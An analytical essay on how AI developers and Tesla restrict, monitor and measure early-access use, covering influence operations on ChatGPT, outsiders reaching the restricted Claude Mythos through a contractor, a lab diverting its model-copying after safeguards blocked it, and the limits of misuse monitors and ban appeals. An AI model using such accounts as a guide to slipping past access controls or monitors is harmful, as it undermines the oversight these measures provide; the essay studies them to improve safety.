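In one case, model-level safeguards seem to have prevented some misuse of Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards, and switched to copying an older Claude model and another American company's model.

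### When the model is a small part of the operation

Propaganda campaigns are difficult to measure because a developer sees only the work they do with its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) began as an investigation of some AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had not written the articles. The people behind the accounts, very likely in Russia, used it mostly for the posts.

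The website had existed since February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI's report, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that it published nothing until October 2025. OpenAI did not say when the ChatGPT accounts became active. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its name does not prove cooperation. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whom the website listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had nothing to do with it.

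OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation that had got further. The operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that those employees produced much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to forge leaked documents.

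According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far propaganda spreads. OpenAI had not disrupted an operation at that level before. An Iranian operation in the same report had placed almost 100 articles under false names before OpenAI banned its accounts.

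Monitoring partly succeeded in these cases. A few promotional posts led OpenAI to a fake institution, and the Russian operators' paperwork described work they had done without ChatGPT. But OpenAI could discover this only because the operators had used ChatGPT for something incriminating. If they had written their reports without it, OpenAI would have seen much less of the operation.

Threat reports also give a distorted picture of who misuses AI. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. Even a complete list of bans would be skewed, because it would leave out users who were never caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. That may be true, but if the most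 skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the sample contains too few of them.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known failure to control access involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people from a private online forum began using it the same day. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and its reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

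The group reportedly reached the model through the systems of an Anthropic contractor. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that an employee of the contractor appeared to have helped. The group used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

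The Discord group's members do not seem to have attacked anyone. Bloomberg's source said they were not using Mythos for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* adds that they were building simple websites. One member claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Later in April, the technology site VKTR reported that the investigation was still under way. Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had ended the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious activity on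 Mythos in the cyber operations it had disrupted since December 2025, which fits the group's account of itself.

It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the group before journalists contacted it. If the reports are right, it had either not noticed these people in two weeks or not managed to remove them. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks isn't designed to flag somebody building a simple website, so to catch this group, the company would have had to notice who was using the model and from where. OpenAI has a check of this kind, which requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to list their internet addresses in advance, but it might not stop people who work through an approved contractor's systems.

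David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Arithmetic supports his view. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. If each person's chance is 1 in 1,000, it is over 99%. Vetting organisations may lower each person's chance, but every organisation a developer adds gives more people access.

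Lindner also guessed that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but the forum had an insider's help. The restriction failed only partly, since it still kept the model from most of the public. But Anthropic had restricted the model to keep it away from people who might do serious damage, and it was largely luck that this group was harmless. A criminal with the same access would have had two weeks to look for flaws in other people's software.

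### Misuse by approved members

The people in the Mythos case had never passed any screening. To judge how well trusted access works, we would also need to know how often approved members break the rules. Anthropic's ban total does not separate members of its trusted access schemes from the millions of other people it bans.

A separate figure would be useful but would need context. Suppose Anthropic announced that it had removed none of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. There might have been no misuse, or the monitors might have missed it. Even with perfect monitoring, the true misuse rate could be as high as 1.5% under the 3/n rule, and a single member misusing a model like Mythos could do a great deal of harm.

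Developers could make such figures more informative by publishing how they discovered each case and how long the misuse had lasted. A count of removals does not distinguish a member whom the monitors caught on the first day, which is evidence that monitoring works, from one whom a victim reported after three months, which is evidence that it does not.

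## Why data from screened users can mislead

Even if a developer caught every case of misuse in an early access program, the rate it recorded could be far lower than the rate after a general release. An incident rate is an average over different types of user, weighted by how much each type uses the system, and screening changes those weights.

Consider a hypothetical system whose ordinary users cause one incident per million uses, while its malicious users cause 500. If 98% of the public are ordinary, 2% are malicious and everyone uses the system equally often, an open release would have this rate:

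0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 10.98 incidents per million uses

Now suppose that screening keeps out nine in ten of the malicious users. For every 98 ordinary users, the program admits 0.2 malicious ones instead of 2:

(98 × 1 + 0.2 × 500) / 98.2 = 2.02 incidents per million uses

The program understates the open-release rate more than fivefold, although the system is the same and nobody has miscounted. Stricter screening makes the estimate worse:

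| Malicious users kept out | Incidents per million uses in the program | Open-release rate divided by program rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 10 |

A small program may record no incidents. If 2,000 people pass the 90% screening and use the system 100 times each, there is about a 67% chance of no incidents. A million members of the public using it as often would cause about 1,100.

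### Four sources of error

The calculation covers only the error from how the developer chooses among applicants. Applicants already differ from the public before screening, because most people don't join a waitlist or pay for unfinished driving software.

Data from screened users can also mislead because people behave differently when they know the developer is watching and can expel them. A wider release will have the same effect on behavior only if the monitoring and penalties stay as strong. Tesla forgave strikes for inattention faster as its program grew, so its early testers had more reason to pay attention than its drivers do now.

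Removal distorts the data too. Suppose 100 people join a program in January, five of them each cause one incident a month, and the developer removes those five at the end of January. The program then has no incidents from February to December. The removals worked, but a wider release keeps bringing in new people, and five in every hundred of them may behave as the first five did. In a driving beta, removal can also make the comparison group look worse. A driver whom Tesla suspends from FSD for a week has to drive manually, so a crash that week is counted as a manual driving crash.

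The fourth source is what testers report. They may keep quiet about a problem because they have signed a confidentiality agreement, because they like the company, or because they worry about losing access.

Early access can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If a tenth of the users in the hypothetical program were security experts trying to break the system, and they caused 300 incidents per million uses, the program would record about 31 incidents per million uses even with no malicious users, nearly three times the open-release rate. A program may contain both unusually careful users and unusually determined testers, and there is no reason to expect the errors they introduce to cancel out.

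### Careful drivers hide the software's mistakes

In a driving beta, a crash usually happens when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver doesn't correct it in time. Suppose the software makes one such mistake every 10,000 miles. Drivers who correct 999 of every 1,000 mistakes will crash once every 10 million miles, while drivers who correct 990 will crash once every million miles, ten times as often with the same software.

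Both groups would take over from the software about once every 10,000 miles, so these takeovers, or disengagements, reveal more about the software than crashes do. (They are different from the forced disengagements that earn Tesla drivers a strike.) Disengagements are also much more frequent than crashes, so a small program can measure them. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites an estimate that it would take 100 vehicles driving continuously for 12.5 years to prove with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's fatal crash rate matches the national average.

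Tesla does not publish its disengagement data, so volunteers collect their own. Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD beta testers, runs the FSD Community Tracker, where drivers log problems on the car's screen as they happen. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the tracker showed a critical disengagement roughly every 340 miles. Tesla reported one accident every 7.44 million miles for the first quarter of that year.

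There were about 22,000 critical disengagements for each crash that happened. Most of them probably didn't prevent a crash, but even if only one in 100 did, drivers would have prevented about 220 crashes for each one that happened.

The tracker has its own selection effects. Its contributors are enthusiasts who compete for weekly recognition, and they may choose difficult routes or take over sooner than other drivers would. Tesla's choice of testers could instead have reduced the number of disengagements. Michael Barnard argued in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* that the score selected people who would put up with a slow, cautious car. He thought that in his own years of fast driving, he would have switched FSD off after five minutes. The tracker is probably better for comparing software versions than for estimating how often the average owner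 has to intervene, as long as the same kinds of people keep contributing.

Tesla's robotaxis give some indication of how the software performs without a supervising owner. Fortune (2026) reported that, by Tesla's own metrics, they were crashing about four times as often as human drivers. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from the cars in January 2026, and the driverless ones had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, according to a newsletter article critical of Tesla (Motorhead, 2026). These numbers aren't comparable with Tesla's figures for major collisions, because robotaxi reports include bumps at very low speed. A remote operator was driving in three of the crashes since January.

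### What Tesla claimed for the beta

In 2023, Tesla published accident rates that made its FSD beta look very safe. Cars using FSD off the highway had 0.31 accidents per million miles, compared with 0.68 for Teslas using neither FSD nor Autopilot and 1.53 for the average US vehicle, according to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023).

But Tesla had chosen at least the earlier beta drivers for their high Safety Scores. The score's formula predicts that someone who scores 90 will have 65% more collisions than someone who scores 100, before either turns on FSD. If the beta drivers had scored 100 and the other Tesla drivers 90, selection could explain more than half of the gap between 0.31 and 0.68.

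Where people use the software also matters. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, calculated the size of this effect for Autopilot, using Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

However, in an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, about 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. In another study, which recorded about 3,500 US drivers in their own cars, the crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways. Goodall recalculated both of Tesla's rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, the share in the larger study.

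For example, Autopilot's rate in the first quarter of 2021 was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was f, its rate on other roads was 2.01f, so:

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, which gives f = 22.3

Adjusted rate = 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × (2.01 × 22.3) = about 38.6

| First quarter of 2021 | Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Manual driving, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot's advantage |
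|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported it | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |

Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment cut Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two of the quarters, Autopilot came out slightly worse than manual driving.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. They were 12% of licensed US drivers but only 0.7% of Tesla owners in a survey. Adjusting to the public's age mix raised Tesla drivers' crash rates by about 11%. This makes Teslas look less safe compared with other cars, but it doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed the same driver ages for both.

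These adjustments are rough. Goodall had to assume that Teslas, like other cars, crash about twice as often off freeways, and that every road with a limit of 55 mph or more was a freeway. The MIT cars drove mostly around Boston. The results also cover Autopilot, not FSD. Even so, the results show that a single missing variable can account for most of an impressive safety record.

### Tesla's newer figures

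Tesla now separates its figures by type of road, which addresses part of Goodall's objection. *Article 39*, a collection of evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators, compares FSD in 2025 with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on main through roads, 50% fewer on busy town streets and 40% fewer on minor local roads.

These differences are large, but Tesla acknowledges possible selection effects in the document. It could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, all of which may influence when owners turn FSD on. It describes the results as associations and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". It also attributes part of the record to drivers taking over when necessary, so the figures are better evidence about FSD supervised by its current users than by less attentive ones.

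Koopman, the engineer who criticised the Safety Score, gave a longer list of problems with Tesla's November 2025 report in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla compared cars on FSD, which went 8.9 million miles per major collision, with the US average of 1.5 million, a nearly sixfold difference. But the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features went 5 million miles per major collision, which reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times. Koopman thinks a comparison with similar drivers and conditions might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous.

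Tesla also counts a crash as an FSD crash only if FSD was on at some point in the five seconds before it. NHTSA uses 30 seconds for its own crash reports. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves the crash out of FSD's record. The worst crashes can also be missing from the data, because they sometimes destroy the equipment that reports them.

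In May 2026, Reuters had 11 traffic-safety researchers review Tesla's method and found several invalid comparisons (Carrier Management, 2026). For example, Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a US rate that included much less severe accidents (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026). Tesla argues that federal data on crashes that required towing are the closest match for its major collisions, and that the comparison within its own fleet is more direct anyway. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, replied in effect that Tesla could have used the government's separate category for airbag crashes. Their letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) also complains that Tesla routinely redacts the details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving.

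In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. In July, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 crashes, including four fatal ones, according to Lambert's *Tesla's record month* (2026). That record may simply reflect record mileage, but it is hard to tell because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how far their cars drive.

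Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with airbag deployments rose 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414. Over roughly the past year, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. If crashes are about twice as common off the highway, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 4%. If Motorhead is right, most of the increase needs another explanation, such as less attentive drivers, worse software or more complete reporting.

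### What testers may say

In 2021, Tesla limited what its testers could say about the beta. In a confidentiality agreement they had accepted, Tesla asked them to share their experiences selectively, saying that some critics wanted the company to fail and would misrepresent their feedback (Claims Journal, 2021).

NHTSA relies partly on drivers' complaints to find safety defects. In an October 12 letter, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable". It said limits on what testers could share publicly also made its work harder. It ordered Tesla to hand over copies of the agreements by November 1 or risk penalties of up to $22,992 a day.

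Tesla had apparently already dropped the terms. The day before the date on NHTSA's letter, Musk seemed to confirm on Twitter that the newest beta no longer had them. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage*, hardly anyone had obeyed them, since videos of the software's failures were easy to find. The agreement may therefore have had little effect, though nobody can count the videos that cautious testers decided not to post.

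Companies' reports can also be incomplete. By October 2025, NHTSA (2025) had opened an inquiry into many crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. Until late reports arrive, recent months look safer than they were.

OpenAI's sharing rules for users of its GPT-3-era models are sensible ways to limit harm, but they also make public posts a poor sample of what the models produce. The *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research into the models' weaknesses, but asks users to review each output before posting it and to avoid sharing any that might offend. It also asks researchers to report safety problems to OpenAI immediately.

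During the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI asked testers not to share realistic faces. The company's published flag rate covered only images that users downloaded or shared, so the more testers complied, the fewer realistic faces the sample contained. The preview was therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the public could freely share such images, including fake pictures of real people.

### What OpenAI learned from the DALL·E 3 alpha

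OpenAI tested an early version of its image model DALL·E 3 with a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord. It analysed more than 100,000 requests from ChatGPT and found about 3,500 images of public figures, less than 2.6% of the total, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The model sometimes drew a public figure whom the user had not named.

The 2.6% might not hold for the public, but the finding that the model could draw public figures without being asked would still apply. OpenAI responded by training ChatGPT to refuse some requests, extending its list of blocked names and adding a filter to catch public figures in finished images. OpenAI also found in the alpha that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so it changed how ChatGPT rewrites users' requests.

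The alpha also exposed a weakness that expert testing would have missed. OpenAI was building a classifier to detect sexual images and measured it by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sexual image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The first version scored 98.4% on images from a red team but only 63.7% on images from the alpha. After OpenAI cleaned up the training data and added images in which only a small area was sexual, the score on alpha images rose to 85.1%. Together with a change to how the classifier scanned each image, these changes raised the share of sexual alpha images it detected from 73.5% to 93.9%.

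Red teams try harder than ordinary users to cause trouble, but their attempts can be easier to recognise. A developer that had tested its classifier only on the red team's images would have thought it was nearly perfect. OpenAI reused requests from the alpha to test later versions, and used GPT-4 to write extra requests for problems that were rare in the alpha.

Early data become less useful if the developer changes the system before releasing it widely. Anthropic's first partners used Claude Mythos Preview under strict access controls, while the public later got a similar model with new safeguards. Because the users and the safeguards both differed, the partners' data may overstate or understate the risk of the public version.

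### Ways to correct the data

Goodall's method, reweighting, is the easiest remedy because it uses existing data. The developer measures the incident rate for each type of user, then averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the public. In the hypothetical program that screens out 90% of malicious users, the developer would count each remaining malicious user about ten times.

Reweighting works better for age than for malice. A carmaker can look up how many drivers are under 25, but nobody knows what share of the public would misuse an AI model, and malicious users don't identify themselves. The estimate would also depend on very few incidents, because malicious users in the program would cause an average of only about one per million uses. In a million uses, there is a 36% chance that they would cause none, and reweighting would then give an estimate of about 1 incident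 per million, when the true rate under open release is 11. If the screening worked perfectly, there would be no data from malicious users to reweight.

A developer could avoid this by admitting a random share of applicants without screening them and comparing their behaviour with that of the screened group. This would measure the effect of screening directly, though only for people who apply. Admitting people unscreened might be acceptable for an image generator, but it would be reckless for a model that can break into power grids. No AI developer appears to have published such a trial, though OpenAI could have run one by drawing names by lottery from its DALL·E 2 waitlist.

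Tesla could instead use a lottery to decide which owners get FSD first, then compare all crashes in the two groups, including those in manual driving. Owners who used FSD only in good weather would no longer bias the result, because the comparison would cover both groups' driving in all weather. It would also include a crash eight seconds after a driver took over from FSD. Suppose Tesla had done this with the roughly 360,000 cars in the beta in early 2023, split into two equal groups, and each car drove 1,000 miles a month. At one major collision every 5 million miles, each group would have had about 36 a month, enough to reveal a large difference within a year.

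Developers' most common remedy has been to widen access in stages. OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2, and Tesla lowered its required score step by step. The stages would be more informative if the developer published a prediction before each one. For example, a developer that predicted 2 incidents per million uses would expect about 8 in a stage with 4 million uses. If the prediction were right, 20 or more incidents would occur less than once in a thousand times, so a developer that saw 20 would have good reason to stop and find out what it had misunderstood.

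OpenAI did not publish a prediction of this kind when it announced the weekly batches (Jang). It said it hoped to speed up as it learned more and gained confidence, which left it free to decide afterwards what counted as a good result. Even accurate predictions in the early stages don't guarantee that the last one will be right, because someone planning serious misuse may wait for the general release, when the checks are weaker.

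A simpler method is to include removed users by reporting what share of all the people ever admitted caused an incident, instead of dividing recent incidents by the number of current users. In the January example, the result would still be 5 in 100 in December. OpenAI came close to this with DALL·E 2, because its flag rate included the images that got people removed. But it did not publish how many accounts it had closed or how many people it had admitted, so outsiders could not work out what share of testers had broken the rules.

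## Notice, reasons and appeal for removed users

Most of a monitor's flags are false when most users are honest, so a developer that removes people on weak evidence will remove many who did nothing wrong. A wrongly banned user may lose years of saved work, money they paid in advance and a tool their job depends on. The developer loses one customer among millions, so it has much less reason to find the mistake.

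Suppose a developer wants to ban a malware analyst for asking how a piece of ransomware works. To treat the analyst fairly, the developer would need to have published a rule that a reasonable person could follow. It would have to tell the analyst that they are banned, which rule it thinks they broke and what they did to break it. A person would read the conversation instead of leaving the decision to a classifier. The penalty would fit the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the evidence, so an ambiguous case might lead to a temporary suspension rather than a permanent ban. The analyst could appeal to someone independent of the people who made the decision.

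Courts often require a government to offer similar protections before it takes away a licence or a benefit. But in the US, the constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private companies. A company owes its customers mainly what statutes require and what it promises in a contract it writes itself. That is reasonable for a restaurant, since a customer it turns away can easily eat elsewhere. It is harder to defend when only a few companies sell the most capable security models, because a banned defender may have no equal substitute.

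### What the companies offer

According to its help page on deactivated accounts, OpenAI may close an account because the user breached the usage policy, shared an API key, ignored a warning or failed to complete an identity check. It may also suspend an account temporarily if it suspects that somebody has stolen it. Users can appeal through a link in the email announcing the ban, or through a web form if they can't find the email. The company asks them for "relevant context", which is difficult to provide if they don't know what they are accused of.

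Users banned by Anthropic have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Banned subscribers can export their data without asking permission, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. This makes a mistaken ban much less harmful, since a researcher can take their notes to another service. When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review.

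Both companies have their own staff review appeals, and neither help page gives a deadline for a decision. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than usual.

### How many bans Anthropic reverses

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and reversals for four six-month periods, in its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that led Anthropic to reverse the ban.

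| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

These figures cover all of Anthropic's accounts, not only those in its trusted access schemes. The first two updates mention only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for action, while the two most recent also include breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. If Anthropic changed what it counted as well as the wording, the earlier rows are not fully comparable with the later ones. But the change of wording can't explain the eightfold rise in bans in 2026, because the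 January 2026 update already used the broader description.

The overturn rate more than tripled in early 2026, and the published totals fit three explanations. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes, or a single faulty batch of bans could have produced thousands of successful appeals.

They also reveal little about how many people Anthropic wrongly banned, because more than 96% of banned users did not appeal. Some of them were presumably spammers who simply opened another account. Others may have been honest users who gave up, never saw the appeal form or did not need Claude enough to bother. The estimate for early 2026 depends almost entirely on how often Anthropic was wrong about this silent majority:

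| How often Anthropic wrongly banned people who did not appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| A tenth as often as people who appealed | about 158,000 | 1.4% |
| Half as often | about 620,000 | 5.5% |
| Equally often | about 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The last row applies the overturn rate to every ban: 11.4 million × 42,000 / 398,000 = about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But the whole table assumes that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If they recognised only half of the wrongful bans they reviewed, every estimate of wrongful bans in the table would double.

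Anthropic could narrow this range by drawing 1,000 unappealed bans at random and having a person review each one as carefully as in a good appeal. If 50 turned out to be mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 3.8% and 6.5%, or roughly 420,000 to 720,000 people. At ten minutes per case, the review would take one person about a month.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

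On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some users by mistake because of a fault. OpenAI wrote on its status page that it was restoring the "incorrectly suspended" accounts and repairing the effects on subscriptions and credits. The page did not include the cause of the fault or the number of accounts. OpenAI resolved the problem in under three hours and emailed the users whose accounts it had restored, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of the incident record.

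The mistake seems to have been corrected quickly for most of these people, but some users who lost their accounts on the same day did not get them back. One wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that they had been appealing by email for days without a reply, while others had already received an apology.

Another user, rvarella, described the appeal process in more detail in *Account Deactivated*. The user wrote that OpenAI had banned them on June 5 and that an automated message had rejected their appeal. A support agent confirmed that OpenAI had wrongly deactivated some accounts and suggested appealing again. The user replied that the system would not allow it. The agent then checked the records, said the appropriate team had reviewed the account and upheld the ban, and declined to give more information about the decision. The agent also pointed the user to a portal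 for requesting a copy of their data.

The user denied breaking any rule and asked how to disprove an accusation they did not understand. OpenAI may have been right, since the people it banned that day could easily have included a rule-breaker, who would have good reason to blame the fault. But an outsider can't judge the case from the exchange, and the user could not have challenged the evidence even if it was wrong. The agent could have reduced the suspicion by saying whether the fault had affected this account, without revealing how OpenAI detects misuse.

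Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a small number of subscriptions by mistake because of a different error, according to its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). The company fixed the problem about ten hours after identifying it. Companies can correct this kind of error in bulk because one fault affects many accounts in the same way, but when a classifier misreads one person's work, other users' complaints won't reveal the mistake.

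### Bans for "cyber abuse"

Some of the disputed bans in 2026 involved reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. Security researchers and criminals both do this to software to find flaws. Owners also do it to learn what information their devices send to the manufacturer.

In autumn 2026, people were using AI coding agents and a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to examine televisions and other gadgets. Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (November 2026) described a crackdown on this work. Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to October 12.

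The best-documented case involves a security researcher who posts as @log4j. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI banned the researcher for cyber abuse on October 23, two days after @log4j published an analysis of a 2025 Samsung television. The account held about $500 in credit. The researcher insisted that they had only examined their own device and had never used OpenAI's models to find flaws for an attack or to write exploits.

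On October 26, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied to criticism of the bans. According to the article, roon wrote that the blocks were mostly accidental, that the boundary was hard to draw and that reverse engineering had never been prohibited on Codex. Eight days later, OpenAI told @log4j that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored access. OpenAI did not explain in the email what had gone wrong or mention reverse engineering.

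OpenAI reversed the ban on appeal, but this took 11 days and followed a public argument. A researcher with no audience might have waited longer. The user rvarella complained about this in June, writing that they did not have "thousands of followers to make noise". A few anecdotes can't prove that OpenAI favours well-known users. The company could check by comparing how long it takes to reverse publicised bans and other bans.

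Admitting an error did not always restore the user's account immediately. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a doctoral student who studies the security of language models wrote that OpenAI had banned them for cyber abuse, then told them that it had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the account stayed locked. The student blamed an automated final decision that the human reviewer's email had not cancelled. OpenAI's support agent promised to investigate but did not confirm that explanation. If the student was right, OpenAI's human review was not connected to the system that controlled access.

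Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found no official ban on reverse engineering at OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies had classifiers that reacted to the analysis of compiled programs. When Anthropic's classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable or Opus 5.5, Claude Code sends it to the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. This is frustrating for users with harmless aims, such as examining their own television, and some of Anthropic's users reported refusals. But a mistaken switch does much less damage than a mistaken ban, and the user can reverse it without an appeal.

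### The bans of November 2026

A larger group of ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts from November 7 onward. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that most had received no warning email and found out when they tried to log in. Many of the accounts had apparently been registered in bulk, shared a payment card or device with other accounts, or been used to resell access. But some users said they had used ChatGPT normally and lost their accounts only because OpenAI's system had linked them to someone else's.

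OpenAI's support team replied that it could not discuss individual accounts on a public forum and directed users to the appeal form, but did not explain the bans. The company had a strong reason to act against resellers and people copying its models, and users' privacy is a fair reason not to discuss a case in public, but neither prevents it from telling users privately why they were banned.

One subscriber who complained of losing their account was reportedly in OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists. VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) attributes this to a Chinese technology site and adds that OpenAI had rejected several users' appeals within minutes. If the report is accurate, passing the program's screening did not guarantee this person a warning before OpenAI closed the account. A developer usually knows more about a vetted user than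 about an ordinary one, so it can easily check its suspicions by contacting the user or their employer.

### A tester who criticised the product

A user removed without a reason may suspect the company is punishing them for criticism. John Bernal worked on driver assistance at Tesla and published videos of the FSD beta on YouTube, including one in which his car hit a bollard in San Jose. Tesla dismissed him in February 2022 and cut off the beta in his own car.

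Bernal told CNBC that managers had called his channel a conflict of interest, that his written dismissal notice gave no reason, and that he had no strikes when he lost access to the beta. Tesla did not respond to CNBC's questions. If he had no strikes, Tesla's published rules for testers don't explain why he was removed. The company may have ended his access because he no longer worked there, and it may have had a legitimate objection to an employee reviewing its products.

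Cases like this can also make other testers keep quiet about the software's failures. Tesla could have reassured them by giving a reason for the removal and confirming that testers would not lose access for honest criticism.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which the European Commission describes as services that store information at their users' request, to give reasons for closing an account. If a hosting service closes an account because the user provided illegal material or broke its terms, it must tell the user which rule or law it relied on, what facts it considered, any use it made of automation, and how to challenge the decision.

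The DSA requires more of online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Unless they are small companies, platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and must not decide complaints by automation alone. Users can then take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. That body can't impose a binding decision, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

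AI services don't fit these categories neatly. A public catalogue of user-built chatbots looks like an online platform because it distributes what users create. A private conversation with a model isn't shared with the public, and it is unsettled how far storing one makes the developer a hosting service. Companies have described their own coverage differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but not the API, which businesses use to build on OpenAI's models.

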